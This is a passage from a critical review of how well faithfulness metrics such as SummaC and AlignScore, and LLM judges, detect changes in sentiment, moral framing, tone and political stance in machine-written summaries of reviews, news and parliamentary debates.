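AlignScore is missing here too. SummaC has a weak positive correlation with faithfulness (0.25). Its correlations with the other six qualities range from 0.18 to 0.30, and the highest is with relevance. SummaC seems to measure some aspect of overall quality, without being especially sensitive to unsupported statements.

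BARTScore was the best metric on the Yelp reviews but misleading on the Amazon ones, plausibly because it favours summaries whose wording is easy to predict from the reviews. Language models reword and condense a lot, so their summaries may score low even when people rate them highly. This would have mattered much less on Yelp, where only one of the 14 systems was a modern language model. UniEval's 0.17 is also hard to reconcile with its 0.629 on planted political errors. A metric that does well on one collection of opinions can therefore do badly on another, even when both consist of customer reviews.

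The mix of summaries made it easier for the LLM judges to reach correlations of around 0.7. The nine language models had average faithfulness ratings between 4.35 and 4.96. The human summaries averaged 3.98, partly because people had written them in the first person as if they were reviews, and the three older systems averaged between 1.38 and 2.74. Suppose the raters always ranked the nine language models' summaries above the other four. A judge that gave every language model a 5 and everything else a 1 would have a rank correlation of about 0.80, without distinguishing between any two summaries by language models. The judges may do more than separate these two groups, but a correlation of 0.71 doesn't prove it. On the Yelp data, where most of the systems were older, the judges' correlations with sentiment consistency were only 0.38 to 0.49.

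Siledar and colleagues dealt with ties by running each prompt 100 times and averaging the scores, which gives values such as 2.72 instead of 3. Correlations generally improved with more runs. The same technique might have raised the judges' winrates on political opinion, though it would have required 100 times as many runs.

Their general prompt also instructs the judge to explain how far the summary meets the definition before scoring it. In one example, a summary of boot reviews mentioned comfort and the time needed to break the boots in, but not durability, fit or appearance. The raters gave it 2.33 for aspect coverage. With the G-Eval prompt, Mistral listed what the summary covered, did not mention what was missing, and gave an average score of 4.09. With the general prompt, it identified the missing features and gave 2.72. This is one hand-picked case, but the general prompt also raised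 Mistral's correlation for aspect coverage from 0.61 to 0.82 over the whole dataset. LLM judges can evidently detect omissions in short reviews if the instructions lead them to check for them.

### A metric made for reviews

*FactSim* proposes a metric specifically for reviews. GPT-4 reduces the summary and the reviews to pairs of words, such as ("shoes", "comfortable"), and another model measures how similar the pairs are. For consistency, FactSim finds the best match in the reviews for each pair in the summary and averages the results, as SummaC-ZS does with entailment. For coverage, it does the reverse and finds the best match in the summary for each pair in the reviews. If six customers call their tights durable, that opinion counts six times, so a summary that omits it has lower coverage than one that omits a single customer's complaint. The final score is the harmonic mean of consistency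 and coverage, which is low if either is low.

On the Yelp data, FactSim had a summary-level tau of 0.27 for sentiment consistency and 0.26 for aspect relevance, compared with at most 0.17 and 0.06 for SummaC. BARTScore and the GPT-3.5 judge did better than FactSim on sentiment. The comparison again omits AlignScore.

FactSim's weak point is that it may rate words with opposite meanings as similar because they often appear in similar contexts. In the paper's example, "The car is quick" scores 0.84 against "The car is fast", while "The car is slow" scores 0.76, only 0.08 lower. If all the reviewers called a car fast and a summary called it slow, that statement would still get a consistency score of 0.76, and averaging it with the scores for the summary's other statements would shrink the penalty further. The coverage half of the formula counts how many customers hold an opinion, which SummaC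 and AlignScore don't do, but it uses the same similarity scores and so also has trouble distinguishing praise from complaint.

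## Studies of moral framing, sentiment and tone

A summary can report every opinion in its source correctly and still lose the anger or moral judgement behind those opinions. Several teams have measured this loss in machine-written summaries. Most did not run a faithfulness metric on the same summaries, so their results can't show whether a metric would have detected the loss.

### Moral framing, rated by people and scored by SummaC

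Liscio and colleagues ran metrics on summaries from five prompts, looking for one that makes language models keep the moral framing of news articles. They tested the prompts on 60 articles in which annotators had already marked the morally loaded words, about 19 per article. The plain prompt asks for a summary of up to 200 words. The direct prompt adds that the summary should preserve the author's moral framing. The other three also ask the model to keep as many morally loaded words as possible. The chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to find these words itself, the oracle prompt lists the words the annotators marked, and the classifier prompt lists words chosen by a smaller model trained on other annotated articles.

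Three language models wrote the summaries, and the team scored every summary with SummaC and QAFactEval. People rated only the summaries by Llama-3-70B, which had the best automatic scores. Two crowd workers per article highlighted the passages they considered morally framed, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved each passage. Eight researchers in media and communication rated whole summaries on the same scale. Each covered three articles that no other expert rated, so 24 articles have expert ratings.

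| Prompt | Expert rating | Crowd rating | Moral words kept | SummaC | Correlation of SummaC with crowd ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.83 | 3.15 | 5.85 | 0.39 | -0.08 |
| Direct | 3.46 | 3.22 | 6.49 | 0.35 | -0.15 |
| Chain-of-thought | 3.67 | 3.20 | 7.31 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Oracle | 3.71 | 3.33 | 10.02 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Classifier | 3.96 | 3.40 | 8.75 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The experts rated the classifier summaries more than one point above the plain ones. The crowd raters also preferred them, by a smaller but statistically significant margin. However, SummaC scores were slightly lower for the classifier summaries, and QAFactEval fell from 3.76 to 3.70. The plain prompt had the highest SummaC score with all three language models, so anyone using SummaC to choose a prompt would have picked the one whose summaries the experts liked least. The study did not include AlignScore.

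The last column of the table shows whether, under a single prompt, the articles whose summaries scored higher on SummaC also received higher crowd ratings. Liscio and colleagues report no significant correlation between the crowd ratings and any automatic measure. On its own, SummaC's 0.28 for the classifier prompt would be significant at the 5% level with 60 articles. But the paper gives 30 such correlations, and one or two would be expected to reach that level by chance, so the conclusion is reasonable. Still, the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence that the measures and ratings are unrelated, because if the true correlation were 0.2, a sample of 60 articles would produce a significant result only about a third of the time.

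A better reason not to read much into these correlations is that the crowd ratings may be hard to compare between articles. Each worker chose which passages to rate, and those who highlighted more passages tended to give lower ratings, so a low rating may partly reflect a thorough worker. In that case no metric would have done well. Liscio and colleagues also counted how many of the marked moral words survived in each summary. This count is lowest for the plain prompt and highest for the two prompts that the crowd rated best, so it seems to capture something about framing. Yet its correlations with the crowd ratings across articles run from -0.19 to 0.03. Liscio and colleagues conclude that counting moral words can't measure how well a summary preserves moral framing, but the low correlations could instead come from the ratings.

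Comparing the five summaries of the same article would avoid this problem, since each worker rated all five against the same passages. This would amount to a winrate for SummaC on moral framing, which other researchers could calculate from the summaries, scores and ratings the team released.

### Should SummaC have noticed?

A measure of support such as SummaC should ignore much of what the experts were rating, so these results do not necessarily mean it failed. The article on the US climate plan supports "The NGOs criticized the US plan" just as well as it supports a sentence that quotes their condemnation, so an ideal faithfulness metric would give both sentences the same score. Liscio and colleagues use SummaC in this way, taking its steady scores as a sign that preserving moral words does not damage the rest of the summary.

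This defence doesn't cover all the experts' complaints. One expert objected that a summary had lost the speculative tone of the text and presented everything as fact. Another noted that a summary described events as "a blow for the Trump campaign", which the article did not. In both cases the summary goes beyond its source, so a faithfulness metric should penalise it.

Added moral framing accounted for 23.4% of the experts' comments on the chain-of-thought summaries, 14.3% of those on the direct summaries and 2.6% of those on the plain ones. The direct summaries had the lowest SummaC score, which is consistent with their added framing. But the chain-of-thought summaries, which drew the largest share of these comments, scored almost as high as the plain ones. These percentages are shares of comments on 24 articles, not error rates, so they don't prove that SummaC missed the additions, but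 they suggest that it may fail to detect added framing. Lost framing is probably just outside what SummaC measures.

### Sentiment changes between source and summary

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured a simpler property, whether a summary keeps its source's sentiment. They had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews. GPT-4o-mini then classified each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the percentage of summaries whose label differed from the source's, split by the direction of the change.

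| Source and model | Any change | Towards neutral | Away from neutral | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-3.5 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Reviews, Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9 | 9.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Reviews, Llama-3-8B | 14.5 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Reviews, Phi-3-mini | 34.5 | 28.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Interviews, GPT-3.5 | 24.8 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| Interviews, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 12.2 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
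| Interviews, Llama-3-8B | 21.9 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| Interviews, Phi-3-mini | 26.2 | 15.5 | 9.9 | 0.8 |

The paper's headline finding is that models change the sentiment in 21.86% of cases. This figure is the average of the eight rates in the first column of numbers, and it falls to 19% without Phi-3-mini, a small model.

Most sentiment changes in the review summaries are towards neutral, usually from positive. The interviews show no such clear pattern, since negative interviews often get neutral summaries but neutral interviews get negative summaries nearly as often. Complete reversals between positive and negative are rare in both datasets.

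The method depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini's labels. Alessa and colleagues checked them against the customers' star ratings on 500 Amazon reviews and found an accuracy of 92%. Each comparison uses two labels, so an error in either can look like a change in sentiment. If no summary changed the sentiment and GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time on each text independently, the two labels would still differ in about 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of cases, which is roughly the rate that three of the four models had on reviews. The errors probably aren't independent, because a review that is hard to label is likely to have a summary that is hard to label too, so their real effect should be smaller. Still, some of the reported changes must be labeling errors. Nobody checked GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on interviews, where the rates are mostly higher.

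Even correct sentiment labels can differ between a review and its summary without any fault in the summary. In the paper's example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. The judge labelled the review neutral but GPT-3.5's summary negative. The summary mentions the customer's enjoyment of the apps, lists the drawbacks and reports the decision to return the tablet. It looks fair, and "negative" arguably suits the review too. A high score from SummaC or AlignScore would not be a mistake here.

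Asking a model to preserve the sentiment didn't reliably help. It lowered Llama-3.2-3B's rate on interviews from 22.1% to 20.9% but raised its rate on reviews from 14.9% to 24.0%. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, the best of the many remedies tested reduced the rate only from 14.5% to 13.6%.

### Framing in one-sentence news summaries

Sentiment is only one part of framing. "Ministers failed to act" and "Ministers did not act" might both count as negative, but only the first clearly assigns blame. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured framing more directly, in 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from XSum produced by 27 systems, ranging from BART to GPT-4 and Claude. A summary counts as framed if it presents the article through an identifiable interpretation, for example by using evaluative words, assigning responsibility or emphasising one side of the event.

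Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed. To check the votes, an expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when in doubt. The agreement between the majority vote and the expert labels was a kappa of 0.616, well above chance but far from perfect. Among the summaries that the models called framed, the experts agreed on 77.8%. Among those that the models called unframed, the experts considered 16.3% framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the rates. If the models call a share *f* of a system's summaries framed, then

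framing rate = 0.778*f* + 0.163(1 − *f*).

If *f* is 0.6, for example, the rate is 0.53. The correction keeps every rate between 16.3% and 77.8%, so systems look more alike than they do in the raw votes. It also assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes on every kind of summary. The experts labelled only machine-written summaries, so it is uncertain whether the correction works for the human-written summaries used as the baseline.

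The human-written summaries had a framing rate of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Large models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often exceeded the human rates, and nearly all of them did on political news. Small models mostly had lower rates, which Pastorino and Moosavi attribute partly to poor writing that leaves little room for an interpretation. Fine-tuning on XSum also lowered models' framing rates by 8 to 19 percentage points, which is unsurprising because it trained them to imitate the human-written summaries.

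These results are hard to use for judging faithfulness, mainly because they compare a summary with another summary and not with the article. If the article is itself framed, a framed summary may be the faithful one. The human-written summaries are also an unreliable standard, since Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material in most of the XSum references they checked.

In one of the paper's examples, the human-written summary reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. One system's summary instead described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over such products. This is accurate if the BBC article described a growing scandal. Otherwise, the summary has added a claim, and a good entailment model should give it a lower score. Separately, the system's summary omits that the finding came from a study.

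### The experiment that neither study ran

Neither Alessa and colleagues nor Pastorino and Moosavi scored their summaries with SummaC, AlignScore or any other faithfulness metric. Their studies are evidence that summaries often differ in sentiment from their sources and in framing from what a person wrote, but not that faithfulness metrics miss these differences. Pastorino and Moosavi's statement that standard metrics largely miss them remains an assumption. The formulas for SummaC and AlignScore make it plausible for framing by omission, though it is less obvious for a word like "scandal".

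It would be easy to test, because Pastorino and Moosavi have published their labels and, at the speed Laban and colleagues reported, SummaC could score all 15,499 summaries on one GPU in about 36 minutes. A useful test would compare framed and unframed summaries of the same article. Simply comparing averages could mislead, because the large models that frame more often may also make fewer factual errors, which would raise the scores of framed summaries for a reason unrelated to framing.

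A low score on the framed summaries wouldn't show whether a metric works either, because a metric that correctly ignored harmless differences in emphasis would score the same as one that failed to detect added claims. To tell them apart, someone would have to read a sample of the summaries and decide which added a claim and which only changed the emphasis.

### Browser summaries that are accurate but less angry

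*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) measured both tone and support from the source article in the same summaries, though with an LLM judge instead of SummaC or AlignScore. The study collected 13,777 articles from 15 US news outlets and summarised each one with the built-in summarisers of three web browsers. The judge split each summary into sentences and labelled each sentence as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or neither. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%.

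An LLM also rated anger and fear in every article and summary, and a separate classifier rated negativity. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56.1% received a less angry summary. The reverse was rare, with anger appearing in only 2.3% of the summaries of articles that had none. The browsers softened negativity in 34.8% of negative articles and fear in 21.2% of fearful ones, but they also introduced fear into 11.7% of the summaries of articles without it. The figures for each browser, in percent, are more informative:

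| Browser | Supported sentences | Angry articles made less angry | Negative articles made neutral | Fearful articles made less fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3 | 73 | 36 | 27 |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4 | 42 | 31 | 17 |
| Google Chrome | 76.6 | 53 | 37 | 20 |

Edge's summaries had the highest support score but also removed anger most often, so anyone choosing a browser by that score would get the one that changes emotional tone most. This is the clearest evidence so far that a high faithfulness score can accompany a large change of tone, at least when the score comes from an LLM that checks one sentence at a time. However, three browsers are too few to establish a trend, and the averages don't show whether the summaries that lost their anger scored lower or higher than the rest.

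The tone figures also need some caution. A short summary has less room for an angry quotation than a full article. The LLM will also have mislabelled some articles as angry, and if it then labelled their summaries correctly, the summaries would seem to have reduced the anger. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain why Edge toned down 73% of angry articles and Comet only 42%, since both browsers summarised the same articles.

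Xia and colleagues treat the calmer tone as an improvement, along with the weaker partisan slant they also found. That seems fair for readers who want a briefing, but not for those who want to know how strongly a columnist feels. The softening is also not always even-handed, which is a problem even for readers who want a briefing. Edge gave more neutral summaries to 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. The other two browsers did not show this difference.

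### Does preference training make summaries neutral?

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people are likely to prefer and penalises it for drifting too far from the original model. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) suggest that this training teaches summarisers to avoid emotional words because neutral ones are safer. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and measured how widely the sentiment of the summaries varied. A low variance would mean that most summaries have a similar tone.

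Krasitskii and colleagues report that preference training reduced this variance by 30% to 40%, but their detailed results show reductions of 12%, 42% and 65%, depending on the strength of the penalty for drifting. The variance fell from 0.210 to 0.184, 0.121 and 0.073 respectively. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the trained model's more neutral. ROUGE-L, the study's only measure of content, rose slightly from 35.8 to 37.1 as the variance fell. This fits the idea that a summary can match a reference well while losing its emotion, but ROUGE is not a faithfulness metric.

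The proposed cause is also doubtful. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the flattened sentiment to the penalty for drifting from the original model, because sentiment varied least when the penalty was strongest. But a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the original, whose sentiment varied most, and the paper does not resolve this conflict. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) gives the same explanation and proposes a similar remedy, a weaker penalty on emotional words. The flattening may well be real, as the browser study suggests, but these experiments don't explain it convincingly.

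### Keeping the author's political stance

Other researchers have built summarisers that try to keep the author's position. In *P³SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) first tested six existing systems, including ChatGPT and PEGASUS, on 500 news articles. A classifier labelled each article and summary as left, centre or right. The summary's label differed from the article's in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the system.

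P³SUM, the system they then built, uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines the whole summary over 1,000 steps. At each step, the same kind of classifier labels the draft. If the draft's label differs from the article's, the system adjusts the draft towards the article's label. On CNN/DM, 55.3% of P³SUM's summaries kept the article's label, compared with 44.0% for PEGASUS.

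Unusually for work on stance, the paper also reports a faithfulness metric, FactKB, which scores factual consistency from 0 to 1. PEGASUS scored highest on CNN/DM, at 0.94, although it apparently changed the stance of more than half the articles. P³SUM scored 0.93, ChatGPT 0.89 and an older GPT-3.5 model 0.84. Liu and colleagues explain that existing systems often pick out one side of an argument, so everything in the summary agrees with the article but the whole gives a partial picture. The concession-only summary of the rent-cap editorial has the same fault.

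If the stance labels are right, this is good evidence that a factual metric can miss a change of stance, but there are reasons to doubt them. According to the same classifier, 57% of the human-written summaries in CNN/DM and 60.8% of those in XSum changed the article's stance. In XSum, 37.8% supposedly moved all the way from left to right. BBC journalists are unlikely to have done that to their own articles in a single opening sentence, and the classifier is more likely to be unreliable on such short texts. It also gave a right-leaning label to a summary stating that Biden "must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change". Guessing at random among three labels would produce a changed stance in about two-thirds of summaries, which is not far above the reported rates.

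The evidence for P³SUM's success is partly circular, because a political classifier from the same source both steers and grades the summaries. In a human evaluation of 150 political articles, 59% of P³SUM's summaries preserved the stance, which gives some independent support. The evaluation has no human ratings of the other systems, so it can't confirm that P³SUM does better than they do.

The same evaluation found only 49% of P³SUM's summaries factually faithful. That is hard to reconcile with its FactKB score of 0.93, even though the two figures come from different articles and one is an average score while the other is the percentage of summaries without errors. For example, P³SUM's summary of an article about Obama's plan to extend a tax cut for most families described him as someone "who has earned less than $250,000". FactKB may have missed ordinary factual errors, which would make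 it a poor guide to whether steering a summary's stance makes it less accurate.

### Matching the balance of praise and complaint

In *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, Lei, Song and colleagues (2024) address a related fault in summaries of many opinions, which is that summarisers exaggerate the majority view. If most customers like a product, the summary may contain nothing but praise. The team gave each text a polarity score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and trained a summariser with the reward

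polarity reward = −| polarity of summary − polarity of source |.

If the reviews have an average polarity of 0.75 and the summary scores 0.95, the reward is −0.20, and a more balanced summary would earn more. Two further rewards encourage the summary to match the source in meaning and to read naturally. These proved necessary because the polarity reward alone reduced the average polarity gap from 0.178 to 0.125, below the 0.141 for human-written summaries, but also lowered ROUGE-1 from 29.2 to 25.2. With all three rewards, the gap was 0.153 and ROUGE-1 was 28.4. The method also reduced the gap on political news, where polarity runs from liberal to conservative.

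Lei and colleagues had four annotators rate summaries of Amazon reviews for polarity bias and unsupported content, and used no automatic faithfulness metric. On scales from 0 to 1, the training reduced bias from 0.45 to 0.35 and raised the score for avoiding unsupported content from 0.85 to 0.95. The summaries evidently became more balanced without adding unsupported complaints.

A hiking boot example shows that a summary can avoid unsupported content and still be biased. The original summariser praised the boot's fit, arch support and waterproofing, and mentioned no faults. Human raters gave the summary full marks for avoiding unsupported content but rated it as strongly biased towards praise. The retrained summariser added "Some reports of blisters after a few months of use", which removed the bias and left the mark for support unchanged. A faithfulness metric that gave both summaries the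 same high score would match the human ratings for support.

Polarity scores have the same weakness as ExtEval's sentiment measure because both average over the whole text. If customers love a boot's sole and hate its laces, a summary that praises the laces and condemns the sole could match the average polarity of the reviews almost exactly. An entailment metric might catch that error, since no review supports either statement.

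## Studies of debates and political news with several sides

An average polarity score doesn't record what each opinion is about. This is a serious limitation for parliamentary debates, where members speak for and against many proposals at once. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) represent the debate as a graph that links each argument to the proposals it bears on. They build a second graph from the summary and compare the two.

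### A debate as a graph of arguments

Every proposal and argument is a point in the graph. An arrow runs from each argument to the proposal or other argument it supports or attacks. Each point has a base strength between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues give proposals 0.5, the midpoint, and arguments 0.2, which gave reasonable results in their early trials.

A rule called DF-QuAD turns base strengths into final ones. An argument that nothing supports or attacks keeps its base strength. Two supporters with strengths *a* and *b* have a combined strength of *a* + *b* − *ab*, and further supporters join the total one at a time in the same way. Attackers combine by the same formula. If the total support is *S* and the total attack is *A*, a point with base strength *v* ends up with

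*v* − *v*(*A* − *S*)  if *A* is at least as large as *S*, and
*v* + (1 − *v*)(*S* − *A*)  if *S* is larger.

Suppose a council debates a rent cap. One councillor supports it because families are losing their homes. Two oppose it, one because it will stop new building and the other because it will cost too much to enforce. Then *S* is 0.2, *A* is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36, and the cap has a final strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.42. A value below 0.5 means the debate leaned against the cap.

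If someone replies that building elsewhere recovered by the third year, the reply attacks the first objection and lowers its strength from 0.2 to 0.16, which raises the cap's strength to about 0.44. Rebutting an objection therefore supports the cap, though less than a direct argument would.

A summary that drops both objections and keeps only the supporter gives the cap a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. Readers would think the council leaned towards the cap. SummaC and AlignScore could still score this summary close to 1, because the transcript supports its one statement and neither metric penalizes omissions.

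The graph, however, cannot detect invented arguments. A summary that replaced the two real objections with two invented ones would also give the cap a strength of 0.42, exactly matching the source. Comparing strengths shows whether a summary preserves the balance of a debate, but a faithfulness metric must also check that someone in the debate made each argument.

### Two debates in the European Parliament

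Cunningham and colleagues applied this to debates from 2006 to 2008, in which members discussed the numbered paragraphs of a resolution before voting on it. Each paragraph is a proposal in the graph. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku, summarised two of the debates.

Haiku also built the graphs, classifying pairs of sentences by whether the first supported the second, attacked it or did neither. To test how well models do this, three specialists in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments from the debates. Two of them labelled each pair, agreeing 76.6% of the time, and a third settled disagreements. Sonnet 4.5 labelled 74% of the pairs correctly and Haiku 4.5 labelled 68% correctly. A Llama model trained on eight older collections of arguments got only 21% right, worse than guessing among three labels. The team used Haiku because it was cheaper, so roughly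 a third of the links in the graphs may be wrong. The test pairs came from transcripts, and accuracy could be lower on summary sentences, which often combine several arguments.

The table gives the paper's five measures for each summary, with a sentence-level NLI score for comparison.

| Measure | What it records | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
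| Argument relevance | Share of arguments that connect to a proposal | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Pro-con ratio | Average share of a proposal's arguments that favour it | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Preferability-consistency | Share of proposals with the same formal status as in the debate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balance-consistency | Share of proposals on the same side of 0.5 as in the debate | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
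| Accuracy within 0.1 | Share of proposals whose strength is within 0.1 of the original | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Sentence-level NLI | How far the transcript entails the summary's sentences | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The debates themselves had pro-con ratios of 0.53 and 0.50, so Sonnet's summaries stayed close and Haiku's tilted towards approval. The perfect scores for preferability-consistency are uninformative because no proposal had the required status, so the summaries had none to preserve. To have it, a proposal must belong to a set of arguments that don't conflict with each other and can counter every attack on them.

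In the first debate, Haiku's summary does better on the NLI score and Sonnet's does better on balance-consistency. A summary can apparently have more support in the transcript, sentence by sentence, and still show less accurately who opposed what. In the second debate, Sonnet's summary does better on both scores.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that traditional metrics barely distinguish between summaries with very different argument structures, but their own figures don't fully support this. In the first debate, Sonnet's and Haiku's NLI scores differ by 0.09 and their balance-consistency scores by only 0.07. The values for that debate fit a total of 27 proposals. If that is the total, Sonnet kept seven on the correct side of 0.5 and Haiku five. A difference of two proposals is weak evidence for ranking summarisers, though Sonnet stayed ahead when the team changed the arguments' base strength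 to 0.15 or 0.25.

### Contested proposals that look popular

The clearest result concerns individual proposals. These are the strengths of seven consecutive ones in the second debate:

| Proposal | Debate | Sonnet's summary | Haiku's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
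| 15 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

According to the graphs, members were almost evenly divided on most of these proposals, but a reader of Haiku's summary would think that nearly everyone approved of them. Sonnet's summary has the same fault on four of the seven.

Part of this may come from the formula. Strengths combine with diminishing returns, so when both sides have many arguments, both totals approach 1 and the difference between them shrinks toward zero. Suppose 30 speakers support a proposal and 15 attack it, each with a strength of 0.2. Total support is 0.999 and total attack is 0.965, which gives the proposal a strength of 0.52. A summary with six supporters and three attackers keeps the two-to-one ratio but gives the proposal a strength of 0.62, so it fails the test of accuracy within 0.1.

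The debates contain between 107 and 198 arguments each, so "contested" strengths near 0.5 may partly reflect how many people spoke. Sonnet's results for the second debate also suggest this, since several of its strengths are far too high even though its average pro-con ratio barely changed. Haiku's pro-con ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.65, so the formula can't fully explain its results. Strengths close to 0.5 also make balance-consistency fragile, because a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a complete failure.

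Proposal 15, which calls on the European Commission and member states to continue the Better Regulation programme, shows both the promise of the method and its weakness. In Haiku's summary, three sentences support the proposal and one attacks it. In Sonnet's, five support it and six attack it. An editor can see from these lists what Haiku left out, which a single faithfulness score would not show. One of Haiku's three supporting sentences also reports what "the consensus seemed to be". This is a claim about the debate, so a good faithfulness metric should check it against the transcript.

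But many of the links look wrong. Sonnet's six "attacks" on Better Regulation include a remark that state aid amounts to taxation and another about the fears caused by globalisation and the EU's eastward enlargement. Neither has much to do with the programme. For this proposal at least, the graph seems to capture the general mood of the debate more than members' reasons for or against the text.

Nobody rated the four summaries, so it is unknown whether readers would find Sonnet's more faithful. The comparison used a plain NLI score, so the result is not evidence that SummaC or AlignScore fails. AlignScore was good at finding planted errors in political summaries, so it might have ranked these differently.

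### Left, centre and right in one summary

A study of political news did run AlignScore. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, collected 742 articles about 181 events, with at least one article per event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Thirteen open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families summarised the articles on each event together. The team scored the summaries with AlignScore and with five measures of fairness:

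- **Neutral tone:** the share of the summary's sentences that a classifier labels neither positive nor negative.
- **Equal fairness:** the gap between the most and least common political leanings among its sentences. If a classifier labels six of ten sentences right-leaning, three left-leaning and one centrist, the gap is 0.5.
- **Ratio fairness:** the distance between the summary's mix of leanings and that of the articles.
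- **Entity coverage:** the share of the people, places and organisations in the articles that the summary mentions.
- **Entity sentiment:** how far attitudes towards the two most frequent of these differ between articles and summary.

Huang and colleagues used AlignScore to confirm that the summaries were good enough to be worth testing for fairness, and didn't ask whether it favours the fairer models. Their published averages make the comparison possible. Here are the rank correlations between the models' AlignScores and each fairness measure, with the fairest model ranked first:

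| Fairness measure | Correlation with AlignScore |
|---|---|
| Equal fairness | 0.06 |
| Ratio fairness | 0.14 |
| Entity sentiment | 0.28 |
| Neutral tone | 0.29 |
| Entity coverage | 0.56 |

The two measures of political balance are almost unrelated to AlignScore, so choosing a model by AlignScore reveals almost nothing about whether it treats the sides evenly. The largest Llama model has the second-highest AlignScore of the 13 models but the worst equal fairness. The correlation with entity coverage is higher but still borderline, since with 13 models a coefficient has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level.

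The two balance measures rank the 13 models in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of about -0.68. Gemma-3 12B comes first on equal fairness and twelfth on ratio fairness, and the largest Qwen model comes second and last respectively. No metric could match both orderings, so these results don't show that AlignScore failed. The two measures have different aims. If an event has six left-leaning articles, two centrist ones and two right-leaning ones, a summary in the same proportions is perfect by ratio fairness but has a gap of 0.4 by equal fairness.

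The classifier may also undercount centrist content. Even when the articles were evenly divided between the three leanings, it labelled only 4% to 22% of the summary content as centrist, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are biased against the centre, but the article labels describe the outlet rather than the text, and nobody checked the classifier against human judgements of summary sentences.

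The team used AlignScore to compare each summary with each article separately and presumably averaged the results. This method penalises a summary for including what is distinctive about each side. Suppose three outlets cover an event, and a three-sentence summary reports one point from each outlet that the other two did not make. Each article supports only one of the three sentences, so the summary scores about 0.33. A summary of three facts found in all the articles scores about 1. Both summaries would have scored about 1 if the team had treated the three articles as a single source.

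This may be why the models' average AlignScores were so low, between 0.36 and 0.47. It could also explain why most models scored 0.04 to 0.06 lower on events with more than 2,500 words of coverage than on those with fewer than 1,200. Longer inputs tend to contain more articles, so they include more material that any one article lacks. Their lower scores don't necessarily mean that the summaries of longer coverage were less faithful.

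### What people found in summaries of arguments

Neither of these studies asked people to rate the summaries, but others have collected human ratings of summaries of arguments. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Which Side Are You On?*, gave six language models a list of claims on one side of a debate topic, with evidence for each claim, and had them write a short case for that side. Annotators rated the results from 1 to 5 on eight qualities:

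| Model | Faithful | Helpful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.94 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.63 | 4.51 | 4.44 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.59 | 4.40 | 4.38 |
| Bard | 4.53 | 4.34 | 4.20 |
| GPT-3 | 4.51 | 4.37 | 4.31 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.50 | 4.39 | 4.30 |

Every model scored higher on faithfulness than on the other two criteria. Li and colleagues conclude that the summaries are weaker where the task requires logical understanding, and Cunningham's team cites this conclusion as a reason to examine argument structure. The ratings only weakly support it, because all of them are above 4 and a summary can be uninformative without being illogical. The models were also given only one side of each topic, so they could not confuse the two sides or omit the opposing one.

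Li and colleagues trained four small models to find summaries with factual errors, but did not run SummaC or AlignScore. Three of the models labelled every summary as correct. The fourth, a version of Flan-T5 with three billion parameters, flagged 12% of the faulty summaries and no correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 56%. About one in ten test summaries contained an error, so the models had few examples to learn from. This is a poor result for automatic checking of arguments, but it is weak evidence about metrics trained on millions of examples.

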